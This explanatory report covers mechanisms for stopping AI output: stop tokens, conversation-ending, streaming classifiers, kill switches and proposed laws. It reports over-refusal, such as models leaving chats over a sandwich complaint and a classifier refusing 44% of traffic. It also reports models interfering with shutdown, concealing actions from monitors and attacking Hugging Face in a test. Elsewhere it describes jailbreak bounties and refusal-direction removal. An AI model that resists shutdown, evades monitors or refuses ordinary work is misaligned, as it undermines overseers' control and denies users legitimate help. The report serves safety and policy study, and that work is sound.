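4. It fails on different inputs from refusal.

Server enforcement is an advantage only where the provider runs the server. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can delete the check, while the tendency to refuse stays in the weights until someone trains it away. A determined user can do that quickly, given how few updates it took to retrain Llama-2.

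Detection works without a judge only if the token has a single meaning, which rules out the ordinary end-of-sequence token. Even with a dedicated token, a developer needs a judge during testing to find the harmful answers in which the token never appeared. Judging a sample instead of every live answer saves a lot of computation, but the results depend on how well the sample represents real use.

A model learns when to emit a stop token through training, just as it learns when to refuse. Under attack, it may emit the token too rarely, as Gemma did with its reset token. The red flag token worked against prefilling attacks because its training examples placed it partway through harmful answers, and Qi and colleagues improved ordinary refusal in a similar way. Much of the benefit therefore came from where the signal appeared in the training data rather than from the use of a reserved token.

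Having both refusal and a stop token helps more when they fail on different inputs. The same is true of combining the red flag token with a classifier. Refusal and a stop token come from the same weights, and often from training on similar requests, so they are likely to fail on some of the same inputs. GCG's optimized inputs, for instance, weakened refusal and also got past many flags and resets. But experiments with models that can leave a conversation suggest that refusal and stopping can occur separately.

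### Claude's ability to end conversations

A third option, between writing a refusal and emitting a bare token, is for the model to end the conversation. In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 this ability in its consumer chat applications. According to *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), Anthropic is highly uncertain whether the models have a welfare that matters, and it developed the ability mainly as a precaution in case they do. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 tended to end harmful conversations when it could.

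Claude is instructed to end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. It is instructed not to do so when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The model issues the stop, and the application enforces it by accepting no further messages in that conversation. The user can open a new chat at once, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. This protects people from losing a long conversation, but it also makes the feature a weak barrier to someone determined to get a harmful answer.

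Claude's ability to end conversations doesn't always activate when a user expects it to. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes a reporter's attempt to trigger it, in which the model kept chatting. This was a single attempt, and the instruction to end conversations only as a last resort could explain the result.

In October 2026, Anthropic extended its usage policy to forbid sustained and needless cruelty toward its models. Geo News' *Anthropic's new policy allows Claude to end abusive conversations* (2026) quotes the policy as calling Claude's ability to end such interactions the "primary enforcement mechanism". CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* says the ban doesn't cover ordinary frustration, dark fiction or the testing of models. Finance.ua's *Anthropic оновила правила для Claude і заборонила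 «жорстоке поводження з ШІ»* says the policy takes effect on November 12 and that the new rule includes no automatic account ban, although Anthropic's general rules allow warnings and suspensions. A suspension would differ from Claude ending a chat because the company would order it and the user couldn't get around it by starting a new chat.

The welfare motive is controversial. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in an essay that Anthropic is in effect training Claude to think it may be conscious, and that this will make AI harder to control. His objection is to what the model learns about itself, so it would apply much less to a stop that a developer introduced purely for safety.

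### How often models leave

Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, studied what they call bailing, meaning that a model leaves a conversation when it has the option. They offered the option in three ways:

- **A tool:** the model calls it to end the conversation.
- **A string:** the model writes a particular phrase, which software can look for.
- **A prompt:** the software inserts a question asking whether the model wants to leave.

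The tool and the string take little extra computation, but they require extra instructions, which may lose their effect in a long conversation. The inserted question avoids that problem, but answering it takes much more computation, and the order of the choices can affect the result.

The researchers ran three open models on real conversations between people and other chatbots. Each model replied to every user message in turn, and a conversation counted if the model left at any point. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of conversations, depending on the model and the method.

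The true rates are probably much lower. Models were more likely to leave when the transcript contained another model's replies, which may have inflated the figures up to fourfold. For example, GPT-4's stock refusal often led other models to leave, and the researchers couldn't explain why. In addition, about 22% of the departures in response to the inserted question were false. After allowing for both problems, Ensign and colleagues estimated rates of 0.06% to 7%.

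BailBench, a set of 1,630 single messages, 1,460 of them harmful requests, was built to compare more models. Each model gave ten replies to each message for each method. The median rate of leaving the conversation was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open models. A provider could hardly rely on models to leave when they did so this rarely on mostly harmful requests, although many models may have refused instead.

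### Leaving without refusing

Models left without refusing in 0% to 13% of the real conversations, depending on the model and method. Jailbreaks made the difference between leaving and refusing clearer. On BailBench, two Qwen models left without refusing 0% to 2% of the time under normal conditions. After a jailbreak, they refused less often but left without refusing up to 34% of the time.

Removing the refusal direction from Qwen3-8B also raised the rate at which it left, from 3% to as much as 31% with some methods. But when the software asked the model whether it wanted to leave, two of the three altered versions left less often than before. The researchers suspect that the examples used to find the refusal direction included situations in which a model would leave, and that the edit therefore partly removed both tendencies.

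These results support the premise that a stop signal can work where refusal fails, though the measurement has a weakness. With the tool and the string, a model that leaves may write nothing else, so the researchers couldn't observe refusal and leaving in the same reply. They measured the two separately for each message and multiplied:

P(leaves without refusing) ≈ P(does not refuse) × P(leaves)

The formula assumes that, for a given message, the model is equally likely to leave whether or not it would refuse. If a model refuses half the time without the option and leaves half the time with it, the formula gives 25%. The true figure could be as low as 0%, if the model leaves only when it would have refused, or as high as 50%, if it leaves only when it wouldn't have refused. Even if the 34% is correct, a jailbreak that eliminated refusal would still get past both safeguards in 66% of cases.

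Models also left conversations for reasons mostly unrelated to danger. After a user correctly pointed out its mistake, Qwen concluded that it couldn't provide accurate information and left. Other triggers included a message about a rotten sandwich, talk of writer's block and requests to play a role. Users complained that Bing Chat, an earlier Microsoft product, ended conversations too often. Ensign and colleagues suggest milder responses, such as a temporary pause or letting the model skip a reply while the conversation stays open.

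### Agents that may quit a task

Quitting matters more for agents, because one wrong tool call can do lasting damage. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The user's request was harmless but left out something important. Each model worked under three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention quitting, the second allowed it, and the third required it when the agent couldn't rule out harm or needed more information.

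In one example, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. Without the option to quit, the agent sends the money to the first address. With permission to quit, it notices the ambiguity but still sends the money. Under the strict instructions, it quits and asks which address the user meant.

Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The table compares the instructions that didn't mention quitting with the strict ones.

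| Model | Safety, no quitting | Safety, strict | Helpfulness, no quitting | Helpfulness, strict | Quit rate, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 57.6% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 11.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 18.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 | 1.30 | 1.05 | 0.92 | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.0% |

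Across all 12 models, the strict instructions raised safety by an average of 0.40 points, while only permitting the model to quit raised it by 0.17. Bonagiri and colleagues attribute the difference to a "compulsion to act", a strong tendency to finish the task unless the instructions clearly say otherwise. This is direct evidence that a model won't necessarily use a stop signal just because it has one. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, even under the strict instructions.

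The scoring favors quitting because an agent that makes no risky tool call gets the full 3 points for safety, even if it quits at the start. If Claude 4 Sonnet had scored 3 on every task it quit and its usual average on the others, its safety score would have been about 2.45. It actually scored 2.22, so it may sometimes have quit only after taking a risk, or the tasks it continued may have been riskier than average. GPT-5 was already much safer than the other models without quitting, and it came close to Claude's final score while quitting only one task in eight.

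Average helpfulness fell by only 0.03 points, but the effect varied by model. The average for the six commercial models fell by about 0.10, and GPT-4o's score fell by more than a quarter. Every task in the test was also ambiguous and risky, and quitting does the least harm on such tasks. The study doesn't measure how often the strict instructions would make an agent abandon ordinary work.

### A reason and an alternative

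When the agent in the Bitcoin example stops, it also explains that the transfer is irreversible and asks for the missing information, so the user can fix the problem with one reply. Bonagiri and colleagues call quitting a coarse response and suggest that agents should learn to choose between asking a question, requesting permission and ending the task.

When a model refuses in words, a chat user who asks for a dangerous combination of medicines to treat a headache can learn why it is dangerous and where to get urgent advice. If the answer just breaks off, they learn neither, and they may assume a technical fault and try again. A stated reason also lets people with legitimate requests add the context that would make the request acceptable.

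Explaining a refusal can show an attacker what to change in the next attempt, and the stated reason may not be the actual cause. Researchers produced Gemma's warning about yoga by altering the model's activations, though the warning sounded like a judgment about safety.

A provider can train the model to explain its refusal first and then emit a stop token, so the user gets a reason and the server gets a signal it can use to enforce the stop. This order works when the model declines from the start. If harmful text has already appeared, the server needs to stop the output immediately, and the provider can show a fixed message instead of the model's explanation. With a fixed message, the provider can tell the user that the system stopped the answer, but can't suggest an alternative suited to the request unless another program reads the request and writes one.

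## External classifiers that cut off the output

A provider can also use an external classifier to stop the output, so it doesn't have to rely on the model to refuse or emit a stop token.

Many classifiers check only finished answers, so the provider must either delay every answer or risk having to withdraw text the user has already read. A streaming classifier avoids this choice by checking the answer as the model generates it.

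### Scoring an unfinished answer

A streaming classifier works in a loop alongside the model:

1. The model writes a token or a small batch of tokens, and the server passes the text to the classifier.
2. The classifier returns a score between 0 and 1, based on everything written so far.
3. If the score is below a threshold, the server sends the text to the user and the model continues.
4. If the score reaches the threshold, the server ends the answer.

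The difficulty is in training a classifier to judge text that isn't finished. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe Anthropic's first system. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate example conversations from it. Each example answer had a single label y, which was 1 if the answer was harmful and 0 if it wasn't. If p(t) is the classifier's score after t tokens, training minimizes:

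L = λ × L(next token) + Σ BCE(y, p(t)), summed over all positions t

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label. The first term, weighted by λ, is the usual loss for predicting text and helps prevent overfitting.

This formula causes trouble when a harmful answer and a harmless one begin with the same innocent sentence. One label pulls the score for that sentence toward 1 and the other pulls it toward 0, so it settles near 0.5, although nothing harmful has appeared. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, who built Anthropic's next system, solved this for one of its components by giving each position a weight:

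w(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z(u)/τ), summed over all positions u

Here z(t) is the score before conversion to a probability, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. A harmless opening with a low score gets almost no weight, so it adds almost no penalty even if the answer later turns harmful. A high score anywhere in a harmless answer gets a lot of weight. This weighting matches how the server uses the scores, since a single false alarm ends the answer.

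### What the developer's program receives

When a classifier stops Claude, Anthropic's interface returns the partial text, the stop reason "refusal", a category such as "cyber", and a sentence explaining why the system declined the request. As with the test string, the program has to remove or reword the refused turn, or clear the conversation, before continuing.

Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and a classifier's false alarm cuts off the answer after two of five combinations. A program that ignores the stop reason displays the partial list without a warning. If the text ends with a full sentence, the user may conclude that all other combinations are safe.

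A program can avoid this by waiting for the stop reason before it marks an answer as complete. If the reason is "refusal", the program can show the explanation and either remove the partial text or label it as unfinished.

### Anthropic's first tests

Sharma and colleagues wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that get a model to answer most forbidden questions on a subject. They tested a prototype with one classifier for the user's input and another for Claude's output. Through a bug-bounty program, they invited 405 people to seek answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total, and the program offered up to $15,000 for a single method.

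An answer counted as a success if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, but nine succeeded on more than six. When the standard was full detail, no report succeeded on more than five.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which would make it unusable as a product. The bounty therefore shows that very strict classifiers can resist determined attackers, but not that such classifiers are practical to deploy.

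A second version used smaller classifiers and a much longer list of harmless topics, and covered only chemical weapons. Automated jailbreaks succeeded less than 5% of the time, compared with 86% for Claude without classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. This version is far more practical to run, but its low jailbreak success rate was measured with automated attacks, not with people trying to beat it.

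The researchers also measured how much each part of the prototype contributed, using a sample of prompts from the bounty. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without safety training and 14% on one with it. Adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. Most of the protection against these prompts came from blocking requests before Claude wrote anything, but the output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier.

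### A cheaper successor

The first output classifier read Claude's answer without the user's request, so it could miss harm that was apparent only when the two were read together. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer in the context of the conversation. It worked better but used 50% more compute.

They reduced the cost by running a cheap classifier on everything and a more expensive one only on suspicious exchanges. In the final system, the cheap classifier is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that Claude computes anyway:

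p(t) = σ(w · a(t) + b)

The activations at token t are a(t), the learned weights are w and b, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The researchers estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, the server runs the separate classifier. It then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, before converting them to probabilities. In a month-long trial on real traffic, about 5.5% of exchanges reached this second stage.

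The table compares four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Computing cost, first design = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
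| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system uses less compute. The paper's headline figure is a fortyfold reduction from the exchange classifier, but the reduction from the original design is about 29-fold.

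The evidence for better robustness is weaker because the counts are small. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and bounty rules.

Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the two figures come from different measurements. In the newer paper's own comparison, the original design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. All of these results are Anthropic's measurements of its own systems.

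### Monitors from other groups

Other groups have published streaming monitors, and three of them use different rules for when to stop:

- **A running count:** Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, stop the answer once their monitor has marked k tokens as harmful, whether or not they are next to each other.
- **Two in a row:** Qwen3Guard-Stream, which Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) present in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, flags an answer when two consecutive tokens are unsafe or "controversial", a label for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or policy.
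- **One high score or two moderate ones:** Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, stop at a single token with a score of at least 0.975 or two consecutive tokens with at least 0.70.

Requiring more evidence reduces false alarms but lets more harmful text through. When Li and colleagues raised k from 1 to 10, the share of alarms that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a low k for a children's product and a higher one for customer service. Because the count never resets, long harmless answers are more likely to cause a false alarm, as they also are with the red flag token.

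These percentages would be much worse on ordinary traffic. About 44% of the answers in Li and colleagues' dataset are harmful. If one answer in 1,000 were harmful and the monitor made errors at the same rates as with the highest k, only about 6% of its alarms would be correct. Li and colleagues also trained and tested the monitor on separate parts of the same dataset, so the scores may not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of harm.

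The experiments show that a classifier built for finished answers works poorly as a streaming monitor. A 7-billion-parameter model had an average F1 score of 92.8% when it judged complete answers, but 78.6% when it judged them token by token. A monitor of the same size, trained with token-level labels, scored 97.5% on partial answers.

Those labels are hard to get because people often disagree about exactly where harm begins. Zhao and colleagues had several models continue each answer from every possible stopping point. They marked the first point at which at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and another model judged the text up to that point unsafe. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) also uses sampled continuations, to train a monitor that forecasts the risk of a partial answer.

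Qwen3Guard-Stream can stop an answer early, and it scored only about two points lower on average than the version that reads whole answers. But its developers warn that targeted attacks may reduce its accuracy.

### How much the reader sees before the stop

Suppose a classifier's score crosses the threshold only after k tokens of harmful text. The server may also send e more tokens before the stop takes effect. To keep the harmful text from the user, the provider can hold back the latest B tokens in a buffer. The number of harmful tokens the user sees is then:

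harmful tokens shown = k + e − B, or zero if this is negative

At a generation speed of v tokens per second, the buffer delays the text by B/v seconds. The table assumes 50 tokens per second and a server that stops immediately, so e is zero.

| Tokens needed to detect harm (k) | Buffer (B) | Harmful tokens shown | Added wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 20 | None |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.4 seconds |
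| 128 | 20 | 108 | 0.4 seconds |
| 128 | 128 | 0 | 2.6 seconds |
| Any | Whole answer of 607 tokens | 0 | 12.1 seconds |

The last row uses the average length of the Claude answers that Sharma and colleagues sampled. With a short buffer, the user waits only at the start, and then the text arrives at normal speed. Most people read more slowly than 50 tokens per second, so a half-second delay may bother them little. Waiting 12 seconds for every answer removes most of the benefit of streaming.

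The value of e can matter as much as the classifier's accuracy. During Anthropic's bounty, one report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text, but a server bug had let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. With k at 20 and no buffer, a user could have seen up to 148 harmful tokens instead of 20.

The best buffer size depends on how long detection takes. Zhao and colleagues had people mark the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers. In about 86% of the answers, the monitor first flagged harm in that same sentence, so a buffer of one or two sentences would usually have been enough. In 569 samples that included a model's reasoning, harm was harder to locate, and the monitor detected it within 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

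Li and colleagues' monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average. The harmful answers in their dataset average about 416 words, so without a buffer, a user might see around 75 words before the stop. Some of that text may be a harmless introduction, but it can also contain a usable instruction.

Most accuracy scores ignore this delay. In its streaming tests, *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts an answer as flagged if the monitor reacts at any point, so a stop at the last word scores the same as one at the first. Cunningham and colleagues used a similar rule in their tests on recorded jailbreaks and acknowledge that it may understate the attack success rate.

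Sharma and colleagues checked whether their output classifier stopped answers too late. They took 10,000 jailbreak attempts and cut each answer where the classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases (1.17%), the text before the cut was already harmful, according to a language model that compared it with an unprotected model's answer. The system didn't block another 3.3% of the attempts. If all of the unblocked answers were harmful, late stops accounted for about a quarter of the system's failures.

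A server can also use the buffer to repair an answer instead of ending it. Zhao and colleagues tested a system that held back 40 tokens and, after a flag, went back and had the model try again, up to five times. On a set of mostly harmful prompts, the share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens, or 1.4 seconds at the speed in the table.

### Compared with a token the model emits

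Red flag tokens and reset tokens can also trigger a stop partway through an answer, but they come from the model that is writing it.

| | Token the model emits | Separate classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of context | Everything the model has read and written | Whatever text the provider passes to it |
| Computing cost | Almost none | A second model, on some or all of the traffic |
| Independence | Same weights as the answer | Its own weights and training |
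| Updating | Quick for the threshold, otherwise retraining the model | Replacement of the classifier alone |

More context can help a classifier, as the exchange classifier's results suggest, but it can also mislead one. Lenin and colleagues found that their first monitor based its labels mostly on the user's request, not the answer. In its training data, 98% of the unsafe answers were harmful from the first token, so the request alone usually predicted the label. When the researchers tested the monitor on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same request, it classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. Such a monitor would cut off safe answers to alarming questions and miss harmful answers to innocent ones.

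The amount of computation a classifier needs depends a good deal on its design. A classifier built for finished answers has to reread the text at every check. If it checks a 640-token answer every 32 tokens, it processes 6,720 tokens, more than ten times the length of the answer. A streaming classifier keeps its earlier calculations and processes each token once. Lenin and colleagues' monitor has 0.8 billion parameters and takes 0.37 milliseconds per token when it checks 64 answers at once on one high-end graphics processor. A model that writes 50 tokens per second takes 20 milliseconds per token, so a monitor this fast would hardly slow the answer.

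Because the classifier has its own weights, it stays the same if a customer's fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals or its red flag token. But models with separate weights can still make the same mistakes. Anthropic built its classifiers from Claude models, and two classifiers trained on the same examples may miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on recorded jailbreak attempts and found that the scores of two separate classifiers agreed with each other more than the scores of the probe, which reads the model's internal activity, agreed with those of one of the classifiers. Adding a probe can therefore bring more variety than adding a second external classifier.

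A probe is harder to keep up to date, however. It depends on one model's activations, so the provider has to train a new probe for each new model. A separate classifier reads text and can monitor several models. As Li and colleagues point out, a company that builds its product on another company's model can update its own monitor even though it can't retrain the model.

### A classifier also makes mistakes

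One objection to external classifiers is that they move the problems of learned refusal outside the model without solving them. A classifier also learns from examples, so it too has blind spots and false alarms. Zhao and colleagues warn that theirs may flag some languages and cultural groups too often. Lenin and colleagues found that monitors can react to single words, such as "coke" when it means the drink. A streaming classifier that makes such an error can cut off a legitimate answer mid-sentence.

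The usual reply is that a provider can test and replace a classifier separately from the model. The provider can run a new version on real traffic without letting it stop anything, count what it would have stopped, and adjust the threshold before release. Anthropic did this with its final system in December 2025. A developer who retrains a model to correct its refusals has to check that it still writes, reasons and codes as well as before. A new classifier needs much less checking because it performs only one task.

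Lenin and colleagues' fix for the monitor that judged requests instead of answers supports this reply. They trained the monitor further on about 106,000 examples designed around its mistakes, then averaged the new weights with the old ones. Its average F1 score on six tests rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell by 38%. They didn't have to change any of the models it monitors.

But testing can miss failures. Participants in Anthropic's bounty program found no universal jailbreak that made the two-stage system answer in as much detail as an unprotected model. Experts outside the program later found universal jailbreaks for the same system, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. The ability to replace a classifier quickly is therefore useful only if the provider keeps looking for such failures after release.

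## Kill switches for the whole system

A kill switch is meant to halt the whole system. An external classifier stops one answer at a time, which does little against an agent that is already moving money or attacking another company's computers.

*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that we "always have something to stop them". Whether that is true depends on what has to be stopped. People use "kill switch" for anything from ending one program to cutting the power to a data center.

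### Levels of shutdown

| Level | What stops | What can continue | Who can usually do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The current answer | The agent's program, which can send another request | The user or the application |
| Session | All queued and active work in one conversation | Background programs and other sessions | The user or the application |
| Agent's process | The program that calls the model and runs its tools | Programs on other machines, scheduled jobs and orders already sent | Whoever runs the machine |
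| Credentials and network access | New actions on outside accounts and services | Computation, and actions that outside services have already accepted | The account owner or network administrator |
| Model's service | All use of the model through its provider | Copies elsewhere, and agents that switch to another model | The provider |
| Hardware | Everything on those machines | The same model on other machines | The data center operator |

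A stop further down the table affects more people, but it doesn't always stop everything that the stops above it would. If an agent has written a program that deletes old files every hour, taking the model offline leaves that program running. Ending the agent's process leaves its password valid, so a second copy of the agent can keep using the same account.

A company that builds an agent on someone else's model can use only some of these levels. The commentator Goryachev points out that such a company can revoke the agent's credentials and take the agent offline in its own environment. Only the provider can stop the underlying model.

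The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on agents on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorized actions. The NCSC recommends an emergency shutdown mechanism so that an organization can quickly "pull the plug" on an agent that behaves unexpectedly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. The NCSC also recommends logs that tie each action to a specific system or user. Without these logs, an organization with fifty agents may know that something is deleting its files but not which agent to stop. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes the advice as interim, with formal guidance to follow.

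### A payment that has already left

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers, misreads an invoice and sends $40,000 to the wrong account:

1. The model writes a tool call with the amount and the account number.
2. The agent's program sends the payment instruction to the bank.
3. The bank accepts the instruction and puts it in a queue.
4. An employee notices the mistake and ends the agent's process.
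5. The bank makes the payment.

The kill switch worked, but it didn't reverse the payment. Revoking the agent's credentials at step 4 would have prevented further payments, but the bank accepted this one while the credentials were valid. Taking the model offline or cutting power to its servers wouldn't have reversed it either. The employee has to separately ask the bank to cancel the payment, and the bank may be unable to recover the money if the recipient has already withdrawn it.

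An abrupt stop can make things worse. If the process ends after an agent pays an invoice but before it records the payment, the restarted agent may find the invoice still marked as unpaid and pay it again. Developers can prevent this by giving each payment a unique number, so that the bank rejects the duplicate.

How much damage becomes permanent depends on the speed of the stop and on how long the bank holds each payment. Let r be the number of wrong payments per minute, D the number of minutes from the first one to the stop, and H the number of minutes for which the bank can still cancel a payment. The number that nobody can cancel is:

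N = r × (D − H), or zero if this is negative

Suppose the agent sends three wrong payments a minute. Monitoring software takes 5 minutes to raise an alert, and staff have 30 minutes to review it before the software pauses the agent automatically. The pause takes another minute to work, so D is 36 minutes.

| Procedure | Minutes to the stop (D) | Permanent payments, no hold | Permanent payments, 20-minute hold |
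|---|---|---|---|
| 30-minute review, then pause | 36 | 108 | 48 |
| 5-minute review, then pause | 11 | 33 | 0 |
| Pause at once, then review | 6 | 18 | 0 |

Pausing the agent first limits the damage most, but it interrupts the agent at every false alarm. A review window avoids those interruptions and suits actions that people can reverse. For payments, a hold can make this slower procedure acceptable if someone also cancels the held payments, since stopping the agent doesn't cancel them.

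### Does the model have to cooperate?

A kill switch is an out-of-band signal that never passes through the model, so in a narrow sense it works whatever the model does. But Semafor notes that models have sometimes tried to interfere with being shut down. The operator therefore has to ensure that the agent can't access the switch or the accounts that control it.

The claim that the switch stops the system as a whole needs three more assumptions:

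- The operator knows about every running copy.
- Halting the process also halts its effects.
- Someone has the authority to act, and is available to use it.

The payment example breaks the second assumption although the other two hold. The employee found the right process and was free to end it.

### Finding every copy

A provider that runs a model only on its own servers has a good record of the copies, because its own software starts them. The record is less complete when customers run the model in their own cloud accounts, and it doesn't include copies run by someone who stole the weights. Nobody keeps a record for a model whose weights are available to download.

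Even a careful search can miss a copy when there are many, and one missed copy may be enough to continue an attack. If an operator has a 99% chance of finding each of 100 copies, and the misses are independent, the chance of finding them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

The operator can reduce this problem by making access expire. CyberMaterial, a cybersecurity newsletter, summarizes earlier NCSC guidance that recommends giving agents only the access they need, for the shortest time, through temporary credentials that the organization can revoke after each task. Suppose every credential lasts ten minutes unless a central system renews it. If the operator stops all renewals, even a copy that nobody has found loses the access they gave it within ten minutes. The copy can still compute and use any other credentials it has obtained. However, a fault in the central system would also stop every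 legitimate agent.

### Who has the authority to act

Goryachev says companies often ask him who may turn off an agent that starts doing something wrong at 11 pm on a Saturday, and how long that will take. He also asks whether anyone has tested the shutdown. The earlier NCSC guidance recommends deciding before deployment who owns the agent, who monitors it and who can shut it down.

Companies also have to choose how many people must agree to a shutdown. Suppose two people are on call and each has a 90% chance, independently, of answering within ten minutes. If either one can order the shutdown, someone can act in time in 99% of cases. If both must agree, the figure drops to 81%. Requiring two people protects against a mistaken or malicious shutdown, so it makes more sense for a service with millions of users than for a single agent.

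If an operator refuses to act, governments could try to cut the electricity, but Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could legally do so quickly. They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. It would presumably do more harm than good against a less dangerous system, and a more dangerous one might not stay on known machines.

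Colgan and colleagues identify five ways in which such an order could fail. Officials may be unable to find the building where the system is running, and the law and the responsibilities of the institutions involved are uncertain. Backup power could also keep the system running, as it did for data centers that lost their grid connection in two recent events. The researchers therefore call the grid a weak backstop at best. If a company won't shut a system down voluntarily, they expect that the realistic way to force it is through the courts.

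### The June 2026 suspension

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive to Anthropic, and in response the company disabled access to its two most powerful models for everyone. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who has since introduced a kill-switch bill, says the government had concluded that the models' safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents. He calls the directive a "blunt trade instrument" not designed for AI emergencies, and argues that it left no option between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world".

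The episode shows that a broad stop can work when a provider controls the servers. But the stop also cut off people who used the models for translation or accounting, along with anyone planning an attack. If 1,000 of a model's ten million users look dangerous, suspending their accounts affects 0.01% of users, while taking the model offline affects all of them.

But a narrower stop would have worked only if it addressed the government's concern. If the safeguards were weak for everyone, the next attacker could have used an account that looked harmless. Anthropic might instead have turned off the models' help with cyberattacks, if it could separate that from ordinary programming, or moved users to an earlier model. Moving users limits the damage to customers only if their products still work with the earlier model.

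Lieu uses the case to argue for a new law, but it also supports part of the opposite argument, because the government obtained a shutdown without such a law. According to Lieu, the government lacked a set of smaller measures and a defined threshold for using each.

### Stop buttons in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Once the high-risk rules apply, providers will have to design these systems so that the person overseeing one can bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The act's recitals, which explain its articles, don't describe how the button should work.

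The safe-state requirement matters when a system's actions can't be undone. A button that ended the payment agent's process halfway through a transfer might not be enough. The agent's software might also have to record what it had sent and cancel any payment the bank was still holding.

Article 14 gives the power to stop a system to a person close to it, not to a regulator. For general-purpose models, Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to Goryachev, Article 93 takes effect on August 2, 2026.

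### The AI Kill Switch Act

After OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed giving the federal government the power to order a stop. U.S. Congress records list the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced in the House on July 23, 2026.

The text of U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to companies that offer an AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The computing power used to develop the system must also have cost more than $100 million at market prices. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. Covered companies would have to be able to do four things:

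- stop the system from generating output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use;
- shut the system down.

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. Lieu had found these intermediate options missing in June.

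An emergency order requires a "covered incident". One kind is unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The others are interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system's concealment of its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a loss of control. After an order, events would follow in this sequence:

1. The company carries out the order, preserves the model's weights and its operating records, and notifies the people affected as far as it can.
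2. It confirms to the Secretary that it has complied.
3. The department checks this through an audit, operating data or an inspection.
4. The company has 48 hours from the order to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force.
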